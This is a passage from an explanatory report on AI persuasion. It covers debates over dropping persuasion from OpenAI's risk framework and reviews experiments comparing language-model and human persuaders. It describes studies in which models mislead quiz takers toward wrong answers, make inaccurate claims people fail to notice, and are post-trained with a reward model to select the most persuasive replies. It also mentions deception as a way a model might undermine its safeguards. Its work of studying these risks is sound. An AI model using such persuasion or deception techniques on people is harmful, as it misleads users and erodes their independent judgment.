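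Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is similar to OpenAI's framework. After OpenAI dropped persuasion, Mowshowitz wrote that similar frameworks at other companies had no persuasion category, so the removal brought OpenAI into line with its competitors. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold five months later. Anthropic's omission is weaker evidence that persuasion belongs elsewhere than OpenAI's decision is, because a company may leave a subject out without having judged where it belongs.

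### The strongest case for leaving it out

A pathogen spreads without anyone's agreement, but a persuasive message works only if a person pays attention to it, accepts it and acts on it. Other people can interfere at each step. Friends object, newspapers check the claims, and the opposing party publishes a reply within hours, perhaps with help from the same model. Rival chatbots may cancel out each other's influence, whereas releasing a second nerve agent would not counteract the first.

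Because the harm builds up slowly, a company also has time to respond. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes a similar argument even about biological and cyber misuse. If people can reach a model only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw it, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does. The argument seems to fit persuasion better, since a few hundred manipulative conversations do much less damage than one successful biological attack. But it doesn't apply to models with public weights, which nobody can recall. It also assumes that someone notices the misuse, which is less likely when the victims believe they changed their own minds.

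The law already covers many of the worst cases. Fraud is a crime even when carried out through a chatbot, and election law in many countries limits campaign spending and foreign interference. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. But democracies deliberately leave most political persuasion legal, including much that is misleading, because few people want the government to decide which arguments are too effective. The law therefore offers little help to anyone who thinks very persuasive but truthful campaigning could be catastrophic, though people who see it as ordinary politics won't think help is needed.

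Persuasion also has good uses that are unusually hard to separate from the bad ones. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A chatbot might use the same skill to talk one person into quitting smoking and another into joining a cult. Biology is useful and dangerous too, but a company can refuse to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious and still answer nearly every question a student asks. Persuasion has no similar set of dangerous instructions to withhold. If a model crossed a persuasion threshold, the company would have to decide which arguments the model should make less persuasively, or to which users.

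A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously because his employer did not allow public comment, thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service. He said the risk is hard to evaluate before release and, in the reporters' paraphrase, "more amorphous and ambivalent" than the risk that AI will help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. OpenAI wants most of its safety tests to run automatically because it releases models more often than it used to. But a good persuasion experiment needs hundreds or thousands of human participants, and its results may be out of date by the time they arrive.

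The forum post's author also supports the removal, writing in a footnote that "this seems right to me". The author is "somewhat worried" about a model's ability to manipulate and deceive, but less worried about its ability to change people's views, which was OpenAI's focus. The same post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so the support doesn't come from loyalty. But the author makes the judgment in passing, without an argument, and these concerns support narrowing the category at least as much as removing it. Google's threshold, which covers manipulation and leaves out honest argument, comes close to matching them.

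### The cost of a longer list

Adding a danger to OpenAI's list of tracked capabilities takes time and money. For each one, the company has to describe how the harm could occur, test every major new model, report the results to an internal group of safety leaders, and prepare safeguards. The company says it sets a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

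Classifying a capability as a catastrophic danger can disrupt a company's work. In 2026, while OpenAI dealt with Astra's cyber capabilities, it kept its largest planned training run on hold and paused many research projects until they met a stricter security standard. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A business will accept this kind of disruption and overhead for a few dangers that its staff believe in. If a disputed persuasion score could also stop a training run, managers might start to treat every threshold as negotiable, including the one for biological weapons.

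This is a good reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't show that persuasion should be the item removed. It is also a weak argument against a research category, which wouldn't stop a release. And a company that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to assess harmful manipulation anyway, so leaving the subject out of its main framework saves less work than it seems to.

### Winning attention

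Some communication researchers accept the experimental results but doubt that they will matter much outside the laboratory. Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes this case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He admits that five years ago he would have been skeptical that chatbots could beat experienced campaigners at getting people to donate money. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is harder and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

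In a typical experiment, researchers pay people to talk to the chatbot, but a campaign has to compete for voters' attention with everything else on their phones. When few voters talk to the chatbot, reaching more of them helps much more than making it more persuasive. Suppose a conversation moves each person who has one by an average of 8 points, and 2 percent of voters have one. The electorate then moves by an average of 0.16 points (8 × 0.02). If engineers make the chatbot 50 percent more persuasive, the figure rises to 0.24. If the campaign instead gets 10 percent of voters to talk to the original chatbot, it rises to 0.8.

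The need to get people's attention also limits the savings. Simon cites a study by Chen and colleagues that compared chatbots with campaign advertisements. They estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people. Traditional campaign methods cost about $100. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but the saving is far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would suggest.

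The point that settled views are hard to change fits everyday experience. Someone who has voted for the same party for thirty years has already heard most of the arguments against it, and probably has friends and habits that keep her loyal to it. Many experiments ask about policies that people have thought about much less. But settled views do sometimes change. Simon himself describes a study in *Nature* in which conversations with a chatbot during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland changed people's preferences between candidates more than traditional video advertisements did.

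Simon's argument applies best to an outsider, such as a campaign or a foreign government, that has to find an audience. It applies much less well to the company that runs a popular assistant, or to an assistant that is itself misaligned. OpenAI's Model Spec describes AI systems that interact with hundreds of millions of people. Those people come with questions, so an assistant that slanted its answers would already have their attention. Many of the questions would be about things on which they have no settled view, such as a new disease, a war that has just begun or an unfamiliar local candidate.

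His article also points to a weakness in OpenAI's rules. He reports that in the largest public study of chatbot persuasion, models became more persuasive when they included more facts, while tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics "did not do very much". OpenAI's 2025 rule for its models prohibited tailored messages but allowed general messages full of facts, which might persuade people almost as well. The rule could still prevent harm to unusually vulnerable people, whom an average across thousands of participants does not reveal. But it probably does little to limit mass persuasion, for which OpenAI depends much more on its ban on campaigning and its ability to catch violations.

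### Objections to OpenAI's decision

Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, mostly described the change to Goldman and Kahn rather than criticizing it. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators, or fold it into its existing rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in areas such as politics, where the persuasive ability of AI was "still a contested issue". By late 2026, researchers had partly settled that issue, since models had proved more persuasive than skilled people in controlled conversations. They still disagree about how much this matters outside experiments, which a company has to judge when deciding whether to set a threshold.

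Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and other policy organizations, was much harsher. She called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris" and said that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't cover danger to an individual child, however terrible, but her point about authoritarian states is stronger. The claim that rivals can argue back holds only if rivals exist, can speak freely and have access to similar tools. A government that controls the country's only permitted chatbots can prevent all three.

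Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. OpenAI did keep deception in its research tier, though mainly as a way for a model to carry out a long attack or undermine its safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave particular risks lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing them.

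Her worry suggests a test for OpenAI's decision. If the company removed persuasion because it lacked a good measure, better measures should lead it to reconsider, but if it did so because it thinks society is responsible for the response, no experimental result would change its decision. OpenAI has promised to review its tracked categories periodically, but it has not said what evidence would lead it to restore persuasion.

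### Gradual harm and catastrophe

A harm can be both gradual and catastrophic. OpenAI defines severe harm by a number of deaths or a dollar amount, with no time limit. In a country of 300 million people, something that killed one person in 100,000 each year would kill 3,000 people annually, and people in most towns would hardly notice. Smoking kills millions of people worldwide each year, usually after decades of use.

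OpenAI's fifth criterion doesn't exclude slow harm either, because it requires a harm to be instantaneous *or* irremediable. A loss of political freedom that took ten years would qualify if nobody could reverse it. To leave persuasion out under this criterion, OpenAI has to believe that the harm is both slow and reversible. The slowness is easy to defend in most cases, but Mowshowitz disputes that the harm is reversible.

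Influence can also build up slowly and take effect on a single day, as in an election. Suppose that over a year, chatbots move 1 percent of all voters from one candidate to the other. A candidate who would have won by 50.5 percent to 49.5 now loses by the same margin, and the country lives with the result for years. This is still far from thousands of deaths, and television advertisements and bad weather can also decide a close election. It would become a catastrophe only if the winner did something drastic, such as starting a war or dismantling the courts, and the chatbots would be only one of several causes.

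Testing a model before release is most valuable when the damage would arrive before anyone could react. When harm builds up over years, a company can watch for it and correct its models, provided it can tell that the harm is happening. That is harder with persuasion than with most dangers. Investigators can identify the chemical used in an attack, while a voter who changes her mind over six months may not know whether the news, an argument with her brother or a chatbot persuaded her.

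Medical researchers had a similar problem with tobacco, because no doctor could prove that cigarettes had caused a particular patient's cancer. They solved it by comparing large groups of smokers and nonsmokers over many years. A similar study of chatbots would need records of what the models told people, which the companies hold. It would also need a comparison group of people who rarely use chatbots, and they get harder to find every year.

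## Whether language models out-persuade people

AI models from 2023 were roughly as persuasive as people, experiments in 2024 and 2025 gave mixed results, and in 2026 the models were clearly more persuasive.

### From written arguments to live debate

The first experiments compared short texts and found GPT-3 about as persuasive as the human writers. Most of those writers were crowd workers, but in one experiment that Salvi and colleagues describe, the model was nearly as persuasive as professional propagandists.

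In 2024 Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied written arguments by successive language models. Liu, Salvi and colleagues cite this work in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) as evidence that each generation was more persuasive than the last. But readers could not object or ask questions, so these experiments were a poor guide to how persuasive a chatbot could be in conversation.

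Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion in live debates. The journal version of their study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, covers 600 debates with 900 Americans. Half of the debates were between two participants, and half were between a participant and GPT-4. A computer picked the question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and assigned the sides. The debaters had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. In half the debates of each type, one side also received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

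GPT-4 clearly beat the human debaters when it had those six facts, and the 81.2 percent increase in odds comes from this comparison. In a simpler analysis, its advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point agreement scale, equivalent to 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 percent higher than a person's, but the interval ran from 16.2 percent lower to 77.3 percent higher, so it may have had no advantage. Human debaters did no better when they had the facts.

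The March 2024 preprint gave nearly the same numbers from 820 participants. Its figure for GPT-4 without personal facts, for example, was 21.3 percent. By then the researchers had finished only 110 of the 150 debates in which a person had facts about a human opponent.

Both versions of the study reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when given six personal facts about its opponent than without them, with a p-value of 0.04. This means a gap at least that large would appear about 4 times in 100 if the facts made no difference. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and raised the p-value to 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The estimated gain from the facts is still large, at 48.7 percent higher odds, but its confidence interval runs from 2.9 percent lower to 127.6 percent higher. GPT-4 with personal facts did beat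 people in this experiment, but the data cannot establish that the facts were the reason.

The weakest part of the design is the human opponents. They received a flat payment of about $3 with no bonus for persuading anyone, and many had to defend a side they did not believe in. When the analysis included only opponents who agreed with their assigned side, GPT-4 with personal facts was still more persuasive, though the smaller sample made the estimate very imprecise. The study had no similar check for motivation. GPT-4's advantage did not come from length, since it was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage and the people wrote more.

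### A quiz with money at stake

Liu and colleagues dealt with motivation by paying both quiz takers and human persuaders for results. Other researchers often cite their paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, who was listed first on an earlier version. The quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers, on general knowledge, illusions and future events. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader had to steer the quiz taker toward an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Human persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose that answer.

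Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was arguing for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for human persuaders. Many would have chosen the correct answers anyway, so the wrong ones are more revealing:

| Persuader argues for | Claude succeeds | Human succeeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

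Claude was noticeably better than people at misleading quiz takers, who lost money when misled. Quiz takers still rejected its wrong answers more than half the time. They knew their partner might be an AI and that its input might not be helpful. Claude also became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that quiz takers had noticed Claude's unreliability.

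The team then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, in a second experiment and found that the results depended partly on the model. That experiment had no human persuaders and compared DeepSeek only with people who took the quiz alone, so it gives less direct evidence than the first on whether DeepSeek persuades better than people do.

The quiz measures choices with consequences, which an opinion survey doesn't. But few people are attached to their answer to a trivia question. The model also had a knowledge advantage, because the rules banned web searches and a language model is trained on far more text than any participant has read. The result is therefore better evidence about bad advice and scams than about politics, since victims of bad advice and scams have to trust someone who seems to know more.

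### Parity in 2025

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found no advantage for the model. Walter asked Americans whether the country should admit fewer immigrants each year and excluded people who chose the middle of the seven-point scale. The persuader tried to move the rest toward the middle. In this experiment, 287 people talked with GPT-4o, 283 talked with a participant from the opposite side who could earn a $1 bonus for changing their partner's opinion, and 277 read a list of arguments.

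All three groups moved toward the middle on average. Those who only read the list moved the most, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The paper's summary describes all three methods as effective, but the change among people who talked with a human was too small to rule out chance.

Walter's experiment lacked a control group that received no persuasion, so some of the change in people's answers may be ordinary drift. The chatbot, the human persuaders and the readers also all had the same list of arguments, and the chatbot took most of its arguments from that list. Later research makes this restriction on the model important, because if a model's main strength is its supply of information, the design removes much of that strength.

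Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, also found that models and people were about equally persuasive. They combined the results of seven studies published by May 2025, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between models and people. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The combined estimate was 0.02 in favor of the models, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If individual ratings typically spread by 25 points on a 100-point scale, the models' lead is half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

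Individual results varied widely around this average. Chance would explain only about a quarter of the variation between comparisons, so models probably did better than people in some settings and worse in others. The studies also differed in their methods. Nearly half of the participants came from the experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which the human persuasion was a campaign advertisement, not a conversation. Two of the 12 comparisons measured how persuasive people thought a message was, which can differ from whether it persuaded them. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old in 2025.

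Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with the type of model, the topic and whether people could reply. None of these made a significant difference on its own. When they tested all three together, models did better in conversation than in single messages. But the researchers acknowledge that 12 results are too few to support such an analysis. The analysis also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The meta-analysis is good evidence against the claim that language models had become better persuaders than people in general by early 2025, but weak evidence about newer models in conversation.

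### The 2026 contest with experts

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which people or AI models tried to persuade 6,923 participants across 18,978 conversations. The researchers, based mainly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, published their plans before collecting the data.

The first three experiments followed the standard design, with typed conversations about British policy proposals that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether they were talking to a human. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's 2025 study of 19 models.

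The researchers recruited strong human opponents for the AI and gave them financial incentives to perform well. They ran a three-week persuasion tournament of 9,475 conversations and invited about the top tenth of the entrants to face the AI. The debaters had nine years of competitive experience on average, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued for the same ones. In each of the expert groups, the four best persuaders won between £250 and £1,000. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, which was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

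The AI beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | Interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, and its other leads come from an analysis that combines three experiments. Overall, the AI moved people by about 13 points, nearly three times as much as an ordinary crowd worker and roughly one and a half times as much as an elite debater.

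Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the group. The AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who knew less about the subject, but was still 5.4 points among the better informed.

No individual human persuader reliably beat the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in the first two experiments. This estimate is uncertain because each person held few conversations (about 8 for a typical crowd worker and 18 for a debater). To reduce the noise, the researchers pulled individual results toward the group average, which also makes it harder for an exceptional person to stand out. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 individual results were significantly above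 the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance if people and the AI were equally good. The experiment rules out many experts being able to beat the AI, but it can't rule out a rare person who could.

People also left conversations slightly more often when their partner was human. The AI stayed ahead when the researchers recalculated its lead under unfavorable assumptions about those who left. Outsiders can check the statistics from the public data, but they cannot examine in detail how either side argued, because most of the conversations contain personal information and are private.

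### Coaching and speed

The coaching tool let the 43 returning debaters argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their own conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a past conversation.

After coaching, the debaters wrote more like the AI. Their messages were 19 percent longer, and they made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point in a direct before-and-after comparison, with an interval from -0.5 to 2.5 points. They may not have improved at all, or they may have made a useful improvement that a sample of 43 people was too small to confirm. They were still well behind the AI.

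In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. The AI lost its lead in the second experiment, when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length.

Speed was easy to control, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. Each day the researchers therefore set a new target for the remaining messages, so that the average would end up at 51 words:

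target for the rest = (51 − share collected × average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations, its new target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters tied, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from 1.7 points behind to 1.6 ahead. The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal one. The AI's lead therefore comes mainly from how much it can write in the time available, and there was no sign that it argues better per word than the best people in the study. In a typical conversation, the normal AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater about 280.

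Language models' lead over people in persuasion should shrink where speed matters less if it comes from writing faster, but it should appear in every kind of conversation if it comes from understanding people better than any human does.

The experiment's rules may also have slowed people down. Participants could not copy and paste, or type while waiting for the other person's reply. The researchers imposed these rules so that nobody could use text from another chatbot, but a real campaign worker would probably have prepared answers ready to paste.

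### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helped because it let the AI supply more information. They used software to find every checkable factual claim in the conversations. The normal AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims also predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

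People's ratings of their partners support this explanation. When the AI was slowed, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by only about half as much. They also thought the slowed AI seemed more human. Warmth and rapport therefore seem to account for less of the AI's lead than information does.

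The evidence is limited because it rests on only thirteen group averages, and the researchers did not vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. The debaters' figures also suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 percent increase, so the debaters must have gone from about 3 claims to fewer than 5. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims may have been slightly more persuasive on average, perhaps because the debaters chose more relevant points.

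Walter found the opposite pattern in his chatbot conversations, where each additional argument went with slightly less movement toward the middle. But he counted arguments rather than factual claims, and the link may not be causal, since a chatbot probably has to argue more with someone who resists. Liu and colleagues proposed that models win because they express more conviction. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested that idea and found that their AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

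The number of claims a persuader makes seems to matter more than their accuracy. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. People were very poor at noticing errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the partner had "lied or made things up". A company that wants its chatbot to persuade honestly therefore can't rely on users to catch its mistakes.

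### Canvassers and real donations

Debaters train to win formal arguments, so the researchers also tested people who persuade the public for a living. The canvassers in the third experiment came from a British fundraising firm and had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They had a week to prepare but were no more persuasive than the tournament winners.

Canvassers do not usually try to change opinions about policy, so the fourth experiment was closer to their normal work. Eighteen canvassers from the firm AppcoUK asked people to give money to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each person could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

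People who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the two effects is more certain, at 14.7 pence with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, though the share of people who gave anything was also 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

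This result weakens the objection that chatbots change only what people say in surveys. But the donors were spending money they had just received from the researchers, and a pound is a small sum. Someone who gives away 50 pence of a bonus may not set up a monthly payment from their own bank account, which a fundraiser would value much more. The canvassers also had to type, although their skill is in talking to people.

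### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals a second time, between five and ten months after the conversations. The comparison uses only the people who returned:

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect months later | Interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
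| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The AI's persuasive effect shrank to about 14 percent of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect shrank to about 5 percent, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. Its effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' did, even though its long, fast messages might have left people little time to think of objections, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

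The researchers found no lasting effect of either kind on donations. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI did not donate a detectably larger share of it than the others.

The researchers had not included the follow-up in their published plan, and about three in ten people from the first three experiments did not take part. But return rates were similar for the AI and human groups, so differences in who came back probably don't explain the AI's remaining lead. A larger gap in the evidence is that everyone in the follow-up had heard the case for a given proposal only once or a few times, while a person who uses a chatbot every day could hear it many times.

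### What "more persuasive than experts" means

Three features of the experiments limit what the phrase can mean: people typed, their partners were strangers, and they were paid volunteers.

The AI's lead depended on speed, and the human debaters were typing about 34 words a minute. People talk at roughly 150, and an AI that speaks aloud has to keep to a pace that a listener can follow, so much of its advantage could disappear in a phone call. It might keep some, because it can recall facts instantly and never needs to pause. Tone of voice and physical presence could also help human persuaders, but the size of that effect is unknown because Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech or in-person meetings. Even if the lead exists only in text, a great deal of political argument and fundraising already happens in text.

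The volunteers had agreed to talk about politics and were paid about £12 an hour, so the persuaders never had to win their attention. Some people who would refuse such a conversation may also be harder to persuade. Studying people without their knowledge would avoid this problem but raise ethical concerns, as researchers found when they secretly tested AI comments on a Reddit forum.

The experts tested also did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, who the researchers say might do better.

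Using strangers as partners in these experiments probably hurt human persuaders more than the AI, since people often take advice from a friend or a doctor because they trust them. A chatbot that out-persuades a stranger may still be less persuasive than a family member. But an AI could also gain from familiarity, as Beth Barnes warned, and none of these experiments gave an AI months to become someone's companion.

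## What makes a model more persuasive

Whether AI persuasion becomes dangerous depends partly on what makes models persuasive. If persuasive ability grew steadily with model size, a few rich companies would have the most persuasive models, and each generation would be more persuasive than the last. If it came mostly from instructions and cheap extra training, many more people could build a highly persuasive model, and nobody could predict how persuasive it would be from its size.

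### Larger models

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested static messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans. Each message argued one side of a policy issue in 150 to 250 words. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but each doubling of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns) added only about 0.9 points. The two most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

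The researchers thought larger models were more persuasive because small models sometimes wandered off the topic, wrote garbled sentences or argued for the wrong side. After they adjusted for these failures, size no longer made a significant difference. The best models had already stopped failing in this way, so the researchers expected the persuasiveness of static messages to reach a ceiling soon. They warned that the ceiling could be higher for models trained to persuade, which they had not tested.

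The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Science* published that December, tested whether larger models are more persuasive, using conversations instead of single messages. Its 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. The researchers measured size by the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, and the largest models had used more than ten thousand times as much as the smallest. Each tenfold increase added 1.6 points to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1.

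Persuasiveness grows slowly with model size, by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computation. The researchers put the effect of a current leading model at 10.6 points. Doubling that through size alone would take about 4.6 million times as much computation (10 to the power of 10.6 / 1.59), even if the trend held far beyond the data.

Size mattered even less among models that had been post-trained by their developers. For these, a tenfold increase in size added 0.3 points, and the uncertainty interval included zero. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, both thought to be much larger than GPT-4o, moved them 10.5 and 9.1 points.

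The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size but differ in post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from general text. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a slightly larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI does not publish its post-training details, so outsiders cannot tell what caused the gain or whether the company intended it. A company that tested for persuasive ability only when it built a bigger model would have missed this change.

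### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also did post-training of their own, in two ways.

The simpler way was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on chosen examples so that it learns to imitate them. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other way used a reward model, a second AI model that judges the replies of the first. The researchers took 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each person had moved, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. Then, at every turn of a new conversation:

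1. The persuading model drafted at least 12 different replies (20 in the last experiment).
2. The reward model predicted how persuasive each draft would be.
3. The participant received the draft with the highest score and never saw the others.

The researchers tried a reward model and fine-tuning on two open models from Meta, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The reward model added 2.3 points to a starting effect of 7.3, an average gain of 32 percent. Fine-tuning added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, and combining the two methods brought no extra benefit. The abstract's figure of "as much as 51 percent" for post-training is a maximum.

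For the companies' own models, the reward model added only 0.6 points to a starting effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model had less to choose from. A simple calculation supports the idea. Suppose the persuasive effects of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, and the reward model's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. The chosen draft will then beat the average draft by about

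1.63 × *r* × *s* with 12 drafts, and 1.87 × *r* × *s* with 20.

Writing eight more drafts raises the gain by only about 15 percent, so a bigger improvement has to come from a better reward model or more varied drafts. All the drafts for a reply followed the same instruction, for example to tell stories, so the reward model could not choose between a story and a statistic. The researchers therefore consider their result a lower bound on what a reward model can do.

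A much smaller experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in stages and had 835 Americans read its texts on ten issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites, which stopped the model from refusing requests. The second used persuasive arguments, and the third used pairs of stronger and weaker arguments. The persuasive arguments raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and the pairs added almost nothing. But the 0.30 figure is relative to the model trained only on conspiracy websites, which may have been an unusually poor persuader. Texts by GPT-4 also persuaded people no better than a neutral text did, which conflicts with most other research. The 2025 study is much stronger evidence on which method works, though neither team tried everything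 that a well-funded company could.

### Facts, stories and moral appeals

Post-training takes data and skill, but anyone can change a model's instructions. In the 2025 study, a computer assigned each conversation one of eight sets of instructions. With one set, the model only had to be as persuasive as it could. With others, it had to tell stories, say that similar people already agreed, appeal to the person's own moral values, or ask about the person's views at length before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing.

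The instruction to supply facts and evidence beat the basic instruction by 2.3 points, and the next best beat it by 1.4. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Campaigners have had some success with these techniques in person, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may find them less convincing from an AI, perhaps because they think it has less empathy. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar pattern in conversations about charity, where a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave.

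The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all the study's conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the explainable differences in persuasion.

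The number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each accounts for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. It must have been picking replies that were better in other ways, perhaps because their claims were more relevant or their wording was clearer.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with an AI that argued against it. The researchers changed one feature at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds or calling the exchange a debate made little difference. Halving the length of the AI's replies left the effect intact, which suggests that extra length is often unnecessary. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced the effect substantially.

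The AI in that study was probably more focused than one arguing about tax policy, because believers had already explained why they held the theory and the AI could use its few words to address those reasons. The result therefore fits the view that facts persuade, but that additional facts matter less and less once the AI has presented the main ones.

### Conversation and tailoring

The 2025 study confirmed that a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation 3.6 points more.

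In Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, conversation had no such advantage. They tested GPT-4 on 3,681 Americans in two experiments, one about immigration and one about whether teachers' own political views belong in the classroom. They expected four approaches to work in this order, from weakest to strongest:

1. A single generic message.
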